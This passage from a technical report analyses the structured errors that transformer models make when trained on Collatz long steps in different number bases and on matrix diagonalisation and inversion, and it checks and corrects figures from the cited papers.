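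Suppose a model knows the last t bits of n. If these bits leave the loop lengths open, suppose it uses the most common pair among the inputs with that suffix, much as the GCD models gave the most common answer in a class. An odd number has 2^(t−1) possible suffixes of t bits, and all but t of them settle both loop lengths. Of the remaining t suffixes, t − 1 agree with one of the reference sequences as far as they go. They settle k but not k', and the most common k' is right for half of the inputs. The last suffix consists entirely of ones. Its most common pair is (t, 1), which is right for a quarter of the inputs. The share of wrong answers is therefore

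((t − 1)/2 + 3/4) / 2^(t−1) = (2t + 1) / 2^(t+1).

For t from 1 to 4, this gives the four accuracies in the table. For t = 5 and t = 6 it gives 82.8% and 89.8%, close to the scores of base 9 (82.6%) and base 33 (88.6%). It also explains why (3, 1) appears early, because three bits are enough to make it the best guess for inputs that end in 111. Some learning curves have smaller steps between the jumps, where a model has learned the new bit for one group of inputs but not yet for another.

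Common pairs come early in this order, so the order might only reflect how often the models saw each pair. Charton and Narayanan checked this by changing the distribution of k in training while still testing on the natural one. In one version, every k from 1 to 16 was equally common, and in the other, the probability of k was proportional to 1/k. Similar rebalancing had helped the GCD models, but here it reduced the accuracy of the odd-base models almost to zero.

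Under the natural distribution, a quarter of all examples have k = k' = 1. This share falls to about 15% with probabilities proportional to 1/k and to 3% with equal probabilities. The odd-base models may need one large class with a single formula to start learning, since without it they did not reach the first step of the staircase. The even-base models still learned. With equal probabilities, the base-24 model's accuracy rose from 99.7% to a rounded 100%, while the base-50 model's fell from 89.5% to 49.3%. Frequency therefore affects whether a model learns, but making long loops more common does not generally make them easier to learn.

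### Removing parts of the task

Computing the long step requires choosing loop lengths and doing a calculation. Charton and Narayanan trained more models on parts of the task to find out which part was difficult.

In one experiment the models had to predict only the apex, (3/2)^k (n + 1) − 1. This removes the second loop, and the remaining loop runs k times, where k is the number of ones at the end of n in binary. Accuracy was higher on average, reaching 99.9% in the best bases, but the staircase remained. Its levels were now 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on, the shares of odd numbers with k up to 1, 2, 3 and beyond. The base-13 model stopped at 50.5%, having learned only k = 1, and the best models handled every k up to 9. One loop of variable length is therefore enough to produce stepwise learning.

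In another experiment, the models only had to output the two small numbers k and k' for a given n, instead of calculating the long Collatz step. They reached 100% accuracy in bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and came within 0.02 percentage points of it in bases 24 and 48. This makes sense, since the digits in these bases show the last bits of n directly or almost directly. In most other bases, accuracy was lower than on the full task. It fell from about 90% to 56% in base 30, and stayed at 25% in every odd base, where the models answered k = k' = 1 for every input.

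The result for the odd bases is strange. On the full task, the base-27 model applied different formulas to inputs with different suffixes and was correct on 71% of inputs, so it must have sorted them by loop length. Yet a model of the same size, also trained on base-27 inputs, did not learn to report those lengths.

Charton and Narayanan suggest that training on the shorter task can get stuck on the answer (1, 1), which is completely right for 25% of inputs and has at least one number right for 75%. They argue that the loss around this answer is so flat that training cannot improve on it. The full task has no equally easy answer. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies that similarly attribute failures on modular addition to a complicated loss.

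A model caught in the trap still has room to improve. A model that has learned only the frequencies of k and k' has an average loss of 4 ln 2, or 2.77, on the two numbers. Learning one more bit of n would let it distinguish k = 1 from larger values and would reduce the loss by ln 2, or 0.69. If the flatness explanation is right, the model stays trapped because small changes to its parameters achieve almost none of this reduction until it can compute the whole bit. Charton and Narayanan offer the explanation as a subject for further study. In his slides, Charton is more tentative and asks whether the harder problem helps because it provides "more signal".

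A third group of experiments tested whether the models first convert n to binary and then read off the loop lengths. If so, odd bases would do worse because the conversion is harder. Charton and Narayanan trained two models for each of 56 pairs of bases, combining 14 input bases with output bases 2, 8, 24 and 32, and trained each model on 700 million integers.

Only eight models reached 98%. Six of them converted base 4 into bases 2, 8 and 32, and two converted base 12 into base 24. The models converting base 4 into base 24 reached 47%, those converting base 36 into base 24 reached 11% and 1%, and all the others stayed below 0.2%. Charton and Narayanan conclude that models learn to convert only when one base is a multiple of the other. This condition is not sufficient, because the models failed for bases 8 and 56 and for bases 3 and 24.

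Given the failures, the models probably don't start by translating the whole input into binary, but the failures don't rule out that the models can find the last few bits. Correctly converting a number just below 10^12 requires all 40 of its bits, whereas a model at the 71.875% level needs only four bits of its input.

A later experiment supports this distinction. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to take a decimal integer up to 999 and output one chosen digit of it in a chosen base from 2 to 30. The models reached 99.83% on combinations of number and base that were absent from training. The last digit of a number in base 7 is its remainder on division by 7, which depends on all its decimal digits. So a small transformer can learn remainders that cannot be read from any single digit, at least for three-digit numbers. It is unclear whether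 this carries over to the nine digits of a typical Charton and Narayanan input in base 27.

### Loops or arithmetic?

Charton and Narayanan conclude that models have little trouble with the arithmetic but have difficulty learning how many times to repeat each operation.

The all-or-nothing accuracies are good evidence that the arithmetic is not the obstacle. The base-11 model calculates (3n + 1)/4 and (9n + 5)/8 almost without error for numbers of up to twelve decimal digits, but its accuracy on other suffixes is below 1%. If the arithmetic were the obstacle, we would expect a model to make many mistakes within the classes it has learned. Most of the wrong answers are also what the formula gives for the wrong loop lengths, which suggests that the models can do the arithmetic. A single step is also easy to learn, at least in even bases. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado,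 2026) reports at least 99.9% accuracy in six of them with 64,000 training integers.

Charton and Narayanan go further and suggest that a model behaves as if it had already learned the general formula for all k and k' and only had to learn when to apply each version. The sudden jumps fit this idea, but a simpler explanation is also possible. The formula for (1, 2) is (3n + 1)/8, which is half of the formula for (1, 1). If each new formula differs this little from one the model already uses, the model could learn it quickly without a general template.

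The conclusion is doubtful for the best bases. The base-2 models predicted the loop lengths with 100% accuracy but κ(n) with only about 98%, so their errors probably didn't come from failing to recognise the suffix. In base 24, the model got only 43% of inputs with k = 10 right and none with k of 11 or more. Yet most of its wrong answers were within 1% of the correct value, while a miscounted loop would usually change the answer by a factor such as 2 or 3/2. These models had mostly predicted the right loop lengths and then made a mistake in the calculation. Inputs with k of 11 or more make up only one in 1,024 odd numbers, and nearly all of the base-24 model's errors disappeared when training included more of these inputs.

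The difficulty thus depends on the base. When the last digits show the binary suffix, choosing the loop lengths is easy, and the remaining errors are mostly arithmetic mistakes on rare inputs. In odd bases, choosing the loop lengths is the main obstacle.

### How do odd-base models find the suffix?

In base 27, the number 149 is written with the digits 5 and 14. The last digit is even although the number is odd, so the last digit alone doesn't determine even the last bit. The remainder on division by 16 depends on a weighted sum of all the digits. From right to left, the weights repeat the cycle 1, 11, 9, 3, which are the remainders of the powers of 27 on division by 16. For 149 the sum is 14 + 11 × 5 = 69, which leaves remainder 5, and the last four bits of 149 are 0101, which is 5 in binary.

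Charton and Narayanan call it a mystery how their odd-base models obtain these bits. Transformers struggle with weighted sums of this kind, their models could not convert numbers from odd bases to binary, and the models trained on loop lengths alone stayed at 25%. They only compared the models' inputs with their outputs. This method can show that a base-27 model separates the suffixes 0101 and 1101, but not how.

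Calculating κ(n) may provide the missing bits. Long division by 8 goes through a number's digits from left to right, carrying the remainder from each digit to the next. The remainder after the final digit gives the number's last three bits. A model that divides large base-27 numbers in a similar way would produce, as a by-product, the information it needs to choose the next formula. A model trained to predict only k and k' does not need to do this division, which would explain why this seemingly easier task proved harder. One way to test this conjecture would be to train an odd-base model on division by 8 and then see whether it can learn the loop lengths.

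## Collatz errors: the right operation, the wrong number of times

For each of 100,000 test inputs, Charton and Narayanan divided the model's prediction by the correct value κ(n). If the wrong answers had nothing to do with the right ones, these ratios would scatter over a wide range. Instead they bunch around a few values, each of which points to a particular mistake:

| Prediction divided by κ(n) | Mistake that produces it | Where it occurs |
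|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2, 4, 8, … | Too few halvings | Odd bases |
| Close to 2, 4, 8, … | Too few halvings, with the last digit forced to be odd | Most even bases |
| Close to a power of 2 divided by the base | The same, with the last digit missing | Most even bases |
| Close to (2/3)^a × 2^l | Too few up-steps | Inputs with a long first loop |
| Close to 1 | Some wrong digits in the middle | The best bases, such as 24 and 32 |

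### Too few halvings

κ(n) is always odd, so the models never saw an even answer in training. Yet 25,082 of the base-27 model's 100,000 predictions were even. All of these are errors, and they make up 88% of the model's errors, whereas a model that guessed the parity would give an even number only half the time.

In an odd base, parity depends on every digit, because a number is even only if it has an even number of odd digits. This explains why the base-27 model could not rule out even answers, but not why it gave so many.

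The excess comes from the second loop. In 75.5% of the model's errors, the prediction was exactly κ(n) times a small power of two, as if the model had halved the apex too few times. When k = 1, for example, the model was right for k' up to 3, and for any larger k' it answered as if k' were 3. The earlier example, n = 149, needs five halvings to get from 224 to 7. Three halvings give 28, four times the correct answer. In base 27, 28 is written 1 1 and 7 is a single token, so comparing the digits would not reveal the factor of four.

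Numbers this small only illustrate the rule, and a real model might answer 149 differently. The models trained on odd integers up to 10^12, so 300 million random examples would include, on average, 0.3 numbers below 1,000.

The base-27 model stopped after two halvings when k = 2, and after one when k was 3 or 4. When inputs needed more halvings than this, 99% of its predictions were power-of-two errors, which hardly ever occurred on other inputs. These errors are all even and make up 21.6% of all predictions. The model's other errors make up 7%, and about half of them are even, which adds about 3.5%. The total, 25.1%, matches the 25,082 even predictions.

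The same reasoning predicts how common power-of-two errors should be in other bases. Suppose a model has learned the last t bits of n, as in the account of the accuracy staircase above. It then handles up to t − k halvings for each k below t, and one halving for k = t. For each k below t, the inputs that need more halvings make up 2^−k × 2^−(t−k) = 2^−t of the total, and k = t adds half as much. The share of power-of-two errors should therefore be

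(t − 1)/2^t + 1/2^(t+1) = (2t − 1)/2^(t+1).

Inputs with k above t make up another 2^−t, and the model should get them wrong in some other way. Here are these predictions beside the observed shares for one base at each level:

| Bits learned | Base | Correct: predicted / observed | Power-of-two errors: predicted / observed | Other errors: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% / 24.8% | 25% / 24.9% | 50% / 50.3% |
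| 2 | 11 | 37.5% / 37.3% | 37.5% / 37.2% | 25% / 25.5% |
| 3 | 19 | 56.3% / 55.9% | 31.3% / 30.9% | 12.5% / 13.2% |
| 4 | 27 | 71.9% / 71.4% | 21.9% / 21.6% | 6.3% / 7.0% |
| 5 | 9 | 82.8% / 82.6% | 14.1% / 13.8% | 3.1% / 3.6% |
| 6 | 33 | 89.8% / 88.6% | 8.6% / 8.0% | 1.6% / 3.4% |

The first five rows agree to within one percentage point. Base 33 has about twice as many other errors as it should, possibly because the model had not fully learned the sixth bit when training stopped.

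The table also resolves an inconsistency in the paper. Let k_max be the largest k for which a model correctly predicts inputs with k' = 1. Charton and Narayanan give k_max as 3 for base 27 in one place but elsewhere list (4, 1) among the pairs the model learned, as do Charton's slides. If k_max were 3, the model could get at most 68.75% of inputs right, and 18.75% would be power-of-two errors. The observed rates are 71.4% and 21.6%, so k_max must be 4.

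Since κ(n) is odd, one can correct a power-of-two error without knowing the answer, by halving the model's output until it is odd. This leaves correct outputs unchanged. It would raise accuracy from 71% to 93% in base 27, and from 37% to 74.5% in base 11. Charton and Narayanan conclude that the models are much better at learning κ(n) than their accuracy suggests.

That is fair for the first loop and the arithmetic. Inputs with k up to 4 make up 93.75% of odd numbers, and the base-27 model found the right k and calculated exactly on almost all of them. But the 93% doesn't measure how well the model handled the second loop. For k = 1, it halved three times whether the input needed four halvings or ten, so its answers give no sign that it could tell these inputs apart.

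### Odd answers in even bases

In an even base, the last digit shows whether a number is odd, and every answer in training ended in an odd digit. The even-base models learned this well. The base-24 and base-32 models made only odd predictions, and no even-base model made more than 843 even predictions.

This creates a conflict when a model halves too few times, because the result is even. Of the base-26 model's 10,675 errors, only 328 were exactly a power of two times κ(n). In 6,004 cases (56%), the prediction was within 0.1% of such a multiple but not equal to it. In 2,322 cases (22%, which the paper rounds to 23%), it was close to a power of two times κ(n)/26 because the output ended one token early, and in 215 cases the output ended two tokens early. The near multiples and truncated outputs account for about 80% of the errors in base 26, and for similar shares in bases 22 and 38.

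For example, n = 725 rises to 1,088 in one up-step and falls to 17 in six halvings. A base-26 model that had learned only five halvings for k = 1 would arrive at 34, written 1 8. Since 8 is even and the output must be odd, the model might change the last digit by one and answer 33 or 35, or stop after the first digit and answer 1.

The model might also answer 47, which is 13 more than 34. In 80% of the near multiples in base 26, the prediction missed the even number by 1, 13 or 169 (13²). The corresponding values are 1, 11 and 121 in base 22, and 1, 19 and 361 in base 38. Charton and Narayanan describe the odd offset as a rounding error forced by the training answers, but do not explain why it takes these values.

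Gomezjurado's formula for halving in an even base suggests an explanation. In base 26, the last digit of n/2 is half the last digit of n, rounded down, plus 13 if the second-last digit of n is odd. For example, 68 is written 2 16, so its half ends in 8. A model that treated the 2 as odd would write 21 instead of 8 and answer 47. Because 13 is odd, this mistake turns an even answer into an odd one. Similarly, when a number is halved twice, changing its third-last digit by one changes the result by 26²/4 = 169. Base 28 would test this explanation. Half of 28 is 14, which is even, so an offset of 14 would leave the answer even. A quarter of 28 is 7, so the explanation predicts offsets of 7 and 49 instead.

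The truncated outputs also seem to result from the preference for odd digits. The base-26 model gave at most 843 even predictions, and 328 of these were exact power-of-two errors, so at most 515 of its 2,537 truncated outputs can be even. If the model dropped the last digit regardless of the one before it, about half of the truncated outputs would be even. It seems to stop early mainly when the digits it has already written form an odd number, as the single digit 1 does in the example of 725.

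### Too few up-steps

Charton and Narayanan call the errors that remain "hard errors". Almost all of them occur on inputs with k above k_max. For these inputs, the models usually answer as if k were k_max and k' were 1:

prediction ≈ ((3/2)^k_max (n + 1) − 1) / 2.

Leaving out an up-step multiplies the result by about 2/3, and leaving out a halving multiplies it by 2. The ratio of the prediction to the correct result is therefore close to (2/3)^a × 2^l, where a = k − k_max and l = k' − 1.

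For example, 159 needs five up-steps (to 239, 359, 539, 809 and 1,214) and one halving, so κ(159) = 607. In base 19, where k_max is 3, the model would stop at 539 and halve it to get 269.5, which is about 4/9, or (2/3)², of 607. The model can only output integers, so it has to round to 269 or 270.

The formula gives a fraction for every input with k above k_max, because the number is still odd after k_max up-steps. This may explain why about half of the hard errors in odd bases are even. One of the two integers nearest to the fraction is always even, and an odd-base model has no easy way to avoid the even one.

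The base-26 model has k_max = 6, and it got all 1,545 test inputs with larger k wrong. Charton and Narayanan set aside 36 predictions close to the correct value and 36 close to a power of two times it. Of the other 1,473, the model was one up-step short in 638 cases, two short in 319, three short in 185 and four short in 65. Each count is roughly half the previous one or less. We would expect this if the model always stopped at the same place, because each additional up-step halves the number of inputs that need it.

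In 82% of these hard errors, the prediction matched the formula with k = 6 and k' = 1. The share was 86% in base 38, 90% in base 19 and 92% in base 27. Some of the roughly 265 exceptions in base 26 also follow a formula with the wrong loop lengths, including 66 with k = 7 and 13 with k = 8. The paper says the rest do too, but lists fewer than a hundred of them.

The models trained to predict only the apex made the same mistake in a simpler form. The base-13 model predicted (3n + 1)/2, the result of one up-step, for almost every n. Models with 75% accuracy predicted (9n + 5)/4, the result of two up-steps, whenever k was 2 or more. For n = 159, two up-steps give 359, which is in the sequence, so no rounding is needed.

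### One rule for right and wrong answers

For each k up to k_max, let h(k) be the largest number of halvings that the model has learned. Its prediction depends on the loop lengths of the input:

1. If k ≤ k_max and k' ≤ h(k), the model answers κ(n), which is correct.
2. If k ≤ k_max and k' > h(k), it halves the apex h(k) times and answers 2^(k'−h(k)) × κ(n).
3. If k > k_max, it performs k_max up-steps and one halving.

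Even-base models then adjust the result to make it odd, and sometimes drop a digit or two. According to Charton's slides, the pattern holds throughout training. A model's answer to a given input should therefore change each time it learns another bit:

| Bits learned | Answer for n = 149 | Answer for n = 159, before rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 119.5 |
| 2 | 112 | 179.5 |
| 3 | 56 | 269.5 |
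| 4 | 28 | 404.5 |
| 5 | 14 | 607 (correct) |
| 6 | 7 (correct) | 607 (correct) |

Charton and Narayanan report that the rule covers more than 99% of predictions for k up to k_max and 85 to 95% for larger k, although their figure for hard errors in base 26 is 82%. They are less consistent about the share of all errors it explains, giving over 90% in the abstract, about 90% in the introduction to the error analysis, and 97% on average in the discussion, without specifying which bases they averaged.

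The share appears to vary by base. Power-of-two errors and hard errors that fit the formula together make up about 98% of all errors in base 27, 97% in base 19 and 94% in base 26. In bases 24 and 32, the rule explains hardly any errors.

The rule is also less precise in some cases than in others. For power-of-two errors in odd bases, it predicts every digit of the wrong answer, so these are structured errors in the strict sense. For near multiples in even bases, it predicts the size of the answer to within 0.1%, which is close for answers that can have twelve or more digits. It doesn't predict the last digits, and therefore which odd number the model will produce.

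### Close misses in the best bases

The base-24 and base-32 models made only 243 and 265 errors. (The paper also gives 245 for base 24, but its percentages and both sets of slides fit 243.) Most of the wrong answers were close to the right one:

| Distance from the correct value | Base 24 | Base 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3% | 93% of errors | 98% of errors |
| Within 1% | 84% | 93% |
| Within 0.1% | 46% | 47% |

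Wrong loop lengths cannot explain such close misses, because miscounting the up-steps by one to eleven changes the answer by more than 5%, whatever the number of halvings.

In the base-24 example near the start of this report, in which eight of the ten digits were right, the model must have used the right loop lengths and made a mistake in the calculation. The correct output is 12,971,744,816,737. Only two odd numbers below 10^12 have this value of κ(n): 449,899,801,599, with k = 10, and 674,849,702,399, with k = 9. Both have k' = 1. The model's answer was only 1,492,992 too large, whereas leaving out a single up-step would have made it a third too small.

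When these models gave a wrong answer, they usually got both ends of the number right and the middle wrong. In base 24, the wrong answers averaged 9.4 digits, of which 4.5 were correct, including the first 2.1 and the last 2.3. The figures for base 32 are similar. The first digits are correct because the wrong answers are close to the right ones. The correct last digits are separate evidence, because a number can be within 0.1% of the right answer and still end in the wrong digits.

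The errors occur mostly when the first loop is long. In base 24, 210 of the 243 errors have k of 8 or more, and in base 32, 251 of the 265 have k of 9 or more. The second loop matters too. For k = 10 in base 24, the model was right on 41 of 55 inputs with k' = 1, on 5 of 31 with k' = 2, and on none with larger k'. (The paper and slides give these counts for k = 9, but they fit the expected number of inputs and the reported 43% accuracy for k = 10.)

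Gomezjurado's models made errors in a calculation that has no loops to count. They learned a single Collatz step, which is n/2 for even n and 3n + 1 for odd n. With slightly too few training examples, the models in bases 2, 8 and 16 were almost perfect on even inputs but much worse on odd ones. Odd inputs are difficult because of the carries. In base 8, tripling the digit 5 gives 15, which carries 1 to the next position, but if the digit receives a carry of 1, the total is 16 and it carries 2. In a run of such digits, a change in the last digit can affect every digit up to the first. For example, 169 and 173 are written 251 and 255 in base 8. Applying 3n + 1 to them gives 774 and 1010, which differ in every digit. In bases 8 and 16, accuracy on odd inputs fell as these runs became longer.

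A single up-step has no such chains in base 24, because 24 is divisible by 3 and each carry depends only on the current digit. But two up-steps multiply by 9. The digit 5 then gives 45, and an incoming carry of 3 raises that to 48, which changes the outgoing carry from 1 to 2. Chains of carries can therefore occur in base 24 whenever k is 2 or more, and larger k also means multiplying by larger numbers. Carries may therefore cause the close misses. Gomezjurado reports which inputs the models got wrong but not what they answered, so it isn't known whether their errors also fell in the middle of the number.

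### Why the models choose these loop lengths

Charton and Narayanan say that the models use the longest loop lengths they have learned so far. The most-common-answer argument, used above for the GCD errors and the accuracy staircase, may explain why.

The base-27 model has learned four bits, so it treats all inputs ending in 0101 as one class, with k = 1 and k' of at least 3. Half of these inputs have k' = 3, and the model halves three times for the whole class. Although 3 is the largest k' it has learned for k = 1, it is also the smallest possible for these inputs, and smaller values are more common.

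Among inputs ending in 1111, the most common pair is (4, 1), which accounts for a quarter of them. The third part of the rule is therefore k_max up-steps and one halving.

However, if the most likely answer has only a quarter of the probability, several less likely answers that begin with the same digit can together outweigh it under greedy decoding. The base-3 model is a useful test because its 25% accuracy suggests that it treats all odd inputs alike. Its usual answer, (3n + 1)/4, is right for a quarter of them.

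Suppose the answer for (1, 1), (3n + 1)/4, begins with the digit 2 in base 3. The answers for (1, 2) and (2, 1) are about half and 3/2 as large, so both begin with 1, and together they are as common as the answer for (1, 1). Once the other loop lengths are included, a model whose probabilities matched the frequencies would start with 1 instead of 2 in every such case, and these cases make up about 43% of all inputs. The base-3 model did much better. Its correct answers and power-of-two errors together cover 49.7% of inputs, or nearly all of the 50% with k = 1. Either it gave (3n + 1)/4 more probability than the frequencies justify, or it could already distinguish inputs with k = 1, for which this formula is right half the time, but could not yet calculate the formula for k = 2.

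The argument also implies that changing how often each k' appears in training should change the errors. If k' = 4 were more common than k' = 3, a model that could not tell them apart should halve four times instead of three. Charton and Narayanan did not try this. In the experiments described above, they changed the distribution of k, which ran from 1 to 16, but not that of k'.

The odd-base models failed under both new distributions. Most scored zero, and none scored above 1.1% when every k was equally common or above 1.3% when the probability of k was proportional to 1/k.

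With equal probabilities, the most-common-answer account explains part of this failure. For a model that had learned nothing about k, the sixteen formulas with k' = 1 would be tied. If it always used k = 10, it would be right on only one in 2,048 inputs in the natural test set. But if each model had used one of the sixteen at random, a few of the 28 odd-base models should have used k = 1 or k = 2 and scored 25% or 12.5%.

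The account fails when the probabilities are proportional to 1/k. The pair (1, 1) is still the most common, with 15% of training examples compared with 7% for each of the next two pairs. A model that used the formula for (1, 1) on every input would score 25% on the natural test set. Even if greedy decoding sometimes led it to another answer, its accuracy should have been well above the observed 1.3%.

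The most-common-answer account may explain which formula a model uses once it can calculate one, but not whether it learns to calculate any. The even-base models show that learning to do so is still possible under the new distributions. With probabilities proportional to 1/k, 12 of the 28 even-base models did better than under the natural distribution, and the base-54 model improved from 90.3% to 97.3%.

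Charton and Narayanan report only the accuracy of the failed odd-base models, not the ratios of the models' predictions to the correct values. Ratios clustered around values such as 3/2 and 9/4 would mean that the models had learned the arithmetic but applied too many up-steps, while scattered ratios would mean that they had not learned any of the formulas.

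## Matrix problems: wrong answers that keep part of the solution's properties

Wrong answers are numerically close to the right ones much more often on matrix problems, whose answers are real numbers, than on the tasks described so far. On those tasks, few wrong answers were close, apart from those of the best Collatz models. For *What is my math transformer doing?* (2022), Charton trained models to diagonalise and invert 5×5 matrices and found that their wrong answers often kept some properties of the correct solution. He concluded that mathematical transformers do not hallucinate absurd solutions but remain "roughly right" when they fail. Charton and Narayanan later cited the diagonalisation result as evidence that such models do not hallucinate.

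### Eigenvectors and condition numbers

The matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) changes the direction of most vectors, but not of (1, 1) or (1, −1). Multiplying M by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), which is three times the original vector, and multiplying it by (1, −1) leaves that vector unchanged. These two vectors are eigenvectors of M, and the factors 3 and 1 are its eigenvalues.

The two eigenvectors are orthogonal (at right angles) because their dot product, 1×1 + 1×(−1), is 0. According to the spectral theorem, every symmetric matrix has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors. Scaled to length 1, the eigenvectors of M are (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). Let H be the matrix with these vectors as its columns, and Hᵀ the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. Then HᵀMH has the eigenvalues 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Diagonalising M means finding the eigenvalues and H.

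The condition number of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, divided by the smallest. For M it is 3/1 = 3. H has orthogonal columns of length 1, so it leaves all lengths unchanged and has condition number 1. A singular matrix has no inverse because it shrinks some nonzero vector to zero. A nearly singular matrix has a very large condition number.

### Right eigenvalues, wrong eigenvectors

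Charton's matrix models read and write numbers as tokens, rounded to three significant digits. For example, 3.14 is written as a plus sign, the token 314 and an exponent of −2. Because of the rounding, he didn't require an exact match. He counted a diagonalisation as correct if the absolute errors in the entries of HᵀMH added up to less than 5% of the sum of the absolute eigenvalues.

The main model diagonalised 92.0% of 50,000 random symmetric 5×5 matrices correctly. Its eigenvalues were right much more often than that, and so were the lengths of the rows and columns of H, which should all be 1. The same was true of two weaker models:

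| Model | Correct diagonalisations | Eigenvalues within 1% | All rows and columns within 1% of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 92.0% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 5×5, half-trained | 70% | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| 6×6 | 43% | 99.6% | 93.1% |

The 6×6 model got 57% of its diagonalisations wrong, but only 0.4% of its answers had eigenvalues off by more than 1%. So at least 99% of the wrong answers had eigenvalues correct to within 1%. By the same reasoning, at least 88% of the wrong answers had eigenvectors that were all the right length.

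When the 5×5 model failed, it usually got orthogonality wrong. In 90% of its failures, at least one pair of successive rows or columns was more than 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) from a right angle, compared with 0.5% of its correct answers.

The 2×2 example shows why such small angles matter. Suppose a model gives both eigenvalues and the first eigenvector of M correctly but rotates the second eigenvector by 0.1 radians, to (0.774, −0.633). Both columns still have length 1, but HᵀMH now has rows (3, 0.30) and (0.30, 1.02) instead of (3, 0) and (0, 1). The errors add up to 15% of the sum of the eigenvalues, so the answer fails. With an angle of 0.03 radians, the error would be 4.5% and the answer would narrowly pass.

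Both answers would pass a more lenient test, which checks whether HDHᵀ reproduces M to within 5%, where D is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Even with the eigenvector turned by 0.1 radians, HDHᵀ matches M to within 4%. *Linear algebra with transformers* (Charton, 2021) applied both tests to the model's answers for 10,000 matrices. The model passed the strict test on 91.1% of them and the lenient one on 95.7%, so at least half of the answers that failed the strict test passed the lenient one.

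About half of the wrong diagonalisations were off by more than 25%. When Charton relaxed the strict test's tolerance from 5% to 25%, accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 95.6%.

### Good inverses with bad products

Multiplying a matrix by its inverse gives the identity, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Charton's inversion model was correct on 89.0% of 50,000 matrices when the product of its answer and the original matrix had to be within 5% of the identity. When he compared the answers with the true inverses instead, 98.2% were within 5% and 99.6% within 25%. At least about 84% of the answers that failed the product test were therefore within 5% of the true inverse.

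A nearly singular matrix can turn a small error in the inverse into a large error in the product. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) has an inverse with rows (101, −100) and (−100, 100). If a model writes 102 instead of 101, its answer is off by 0.25% in total, but the product has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), an error of 100%. The first entry of the product doubles because it is now 102 − 100 instead of 101 − 100. In general, the relative error can grow by a factor of up to roughly the condition number, which is about 400 here.

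Rounding alone can cause a failure. If we multiply this matrix by 3, the true inverse rounded to three digits has rows (33.7, −33.3) and (−33.3, 33.3), and its product with the scaled matrix is off by 20%. A model would fail the test on the scaled matrix even if it reproduced its training answer perfectly.

The three-digit format is probably part of the cause of the inversion failures. In 2021, Charton attributed them to mathematical limits that apply to every numerical algorithm. Inversion does amplify errors in every algorithm, but a standard routine that works with 16 digits can still accurately invert matrices with condition numbers in the hundreds. Charton himself suggested training with greater precision.

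Ji, Wu and Xi (2025), in *Rethinking Neural-based Matrix Inversion*, proved that a wide class of neural networks cannot approximate matrix inversion everywhere. The outputs of such a network are bounded on any bounded set of matrices, but the entries of the inverse grow without limit as a matrix approaches a singular one, so the absolute error can be arbitrarily large. Charton's 98.2% is based on the error relative to the size of the inverse, so the two results are compatible.

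### Predicting failure from the condition number

Charton found that a single number predicts most failures on each task. For diagonalisation it is the condition number of the predicted H, which averaged 1.01 for correct answers and 1.28 for failures. For inversion it is the condition number of the input matrix, which averaged 15.8 for correct answers and 640.5 for failures.

| | Diagonalisation | Inversion |
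|---|---|---|
| Predict failure if | output's condition number is above 1.045 | input's condition number is above 62 |
| Correct answers below the threshold | 99.94% | 99.0% |
| Failures above the threshold | 96.7% | 89.8% |
| Right predictions overall | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Right if one always predicts success | 92.0% | 89.0% |

(The paper gives 99.3% overall for diagonalisation, but the separate rates for correct answers and failures imply 99.7%.)

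The inversion rule can be applied without running the model. The diagonalisation rule needs the model's answer but not the input matrix, because it only measures how far H is from orthogonal. In the 2×2 example, turning one eigenvector by 0.1 radians raises the condition number of H from 1 to 1.105.

The diagonalisation rule would fail if a model turned all its eigenvectors by the same angle, because H would remain orthogonal but would no longer diagonalise the input. For example, turning both eigenvectors of M by 0.1 radians produces an error of 11% but leaves the condition number of H at 1. The 96.7% hit rate means that such failures are rare, perhaps because the model makes separate errors in each column, which almost always leave the columns no longer orthogonal.

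Training on more matrices with large condition numbers, a remedy Charton suggested in 2021, may not remove the failures in inversion. He later trained models on several kinds of symmetric matrix, including one with a median condition number of 190. The model trained on that kind inverted only 16% of those matrices correctly, and the best of the other models inverted 17%.

### What the preserved properties can show

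The evidence in Charton's analysis of diagonalisation does not show that the model learned the spectral theorem, although the analysis is headed "Learning the spectral theorem". By the theorem, a symmetric matrix has a set of orthogonal eigenvectors, but the eigenvectors in the wrong answers are not orthogonal. A model can get the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors' lengths right without representing the theorem.

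The correct lengths are weak evidence of how the model processes its input. A program that always returned the identity matrix as H would also produce orthogonal rows and columns of length 1, but almost all of its diagonalisations would be wrong. Still, closeness to the solution does not fully explain the correct lengths. Charton's figures imply that in at least 40% of the main model's failures, some angle was off by more than 0.1 radians while every length was within 1% of 1. Random errors in the entries would have disturbed the lengths about as much as the angles. The model has evidently learned that the vectors have length 1, but it could have learned this from the training answers alone, just as the even-base Collatz models learned to give odd answers.

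The eigenvalues are better evidence, because they depend on the input. But they are the easier part of the problem, and the model writes them before the eigenvectors. Charton's models needed about ten times as much data to learn diagonalisation as to learn eigenvalues alone. A model that gives a wrong diagonalisation with the right eigenvalues may simply have solved the first part of the problem and failed on the second.

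Some properties of eigenvalues are easy to match without calculating the eigenvalues. For example, eigenvalues always add up to the trace, the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026) tested ten large language models on finding the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices without tools, and nearly all the answers were wrong. Of the 20 answers it classed as ungrounded guesses, 45% had the right sum and 85% respected an upper bound on the size of eigenvalues. For M, the wrong eigenvalues 2.5 and 1.5 would satisfy both conditions. Charton's models did far better, since their eigenvalues taken together were within 1% of the correct ones, which matching the trace alone could not achieve.

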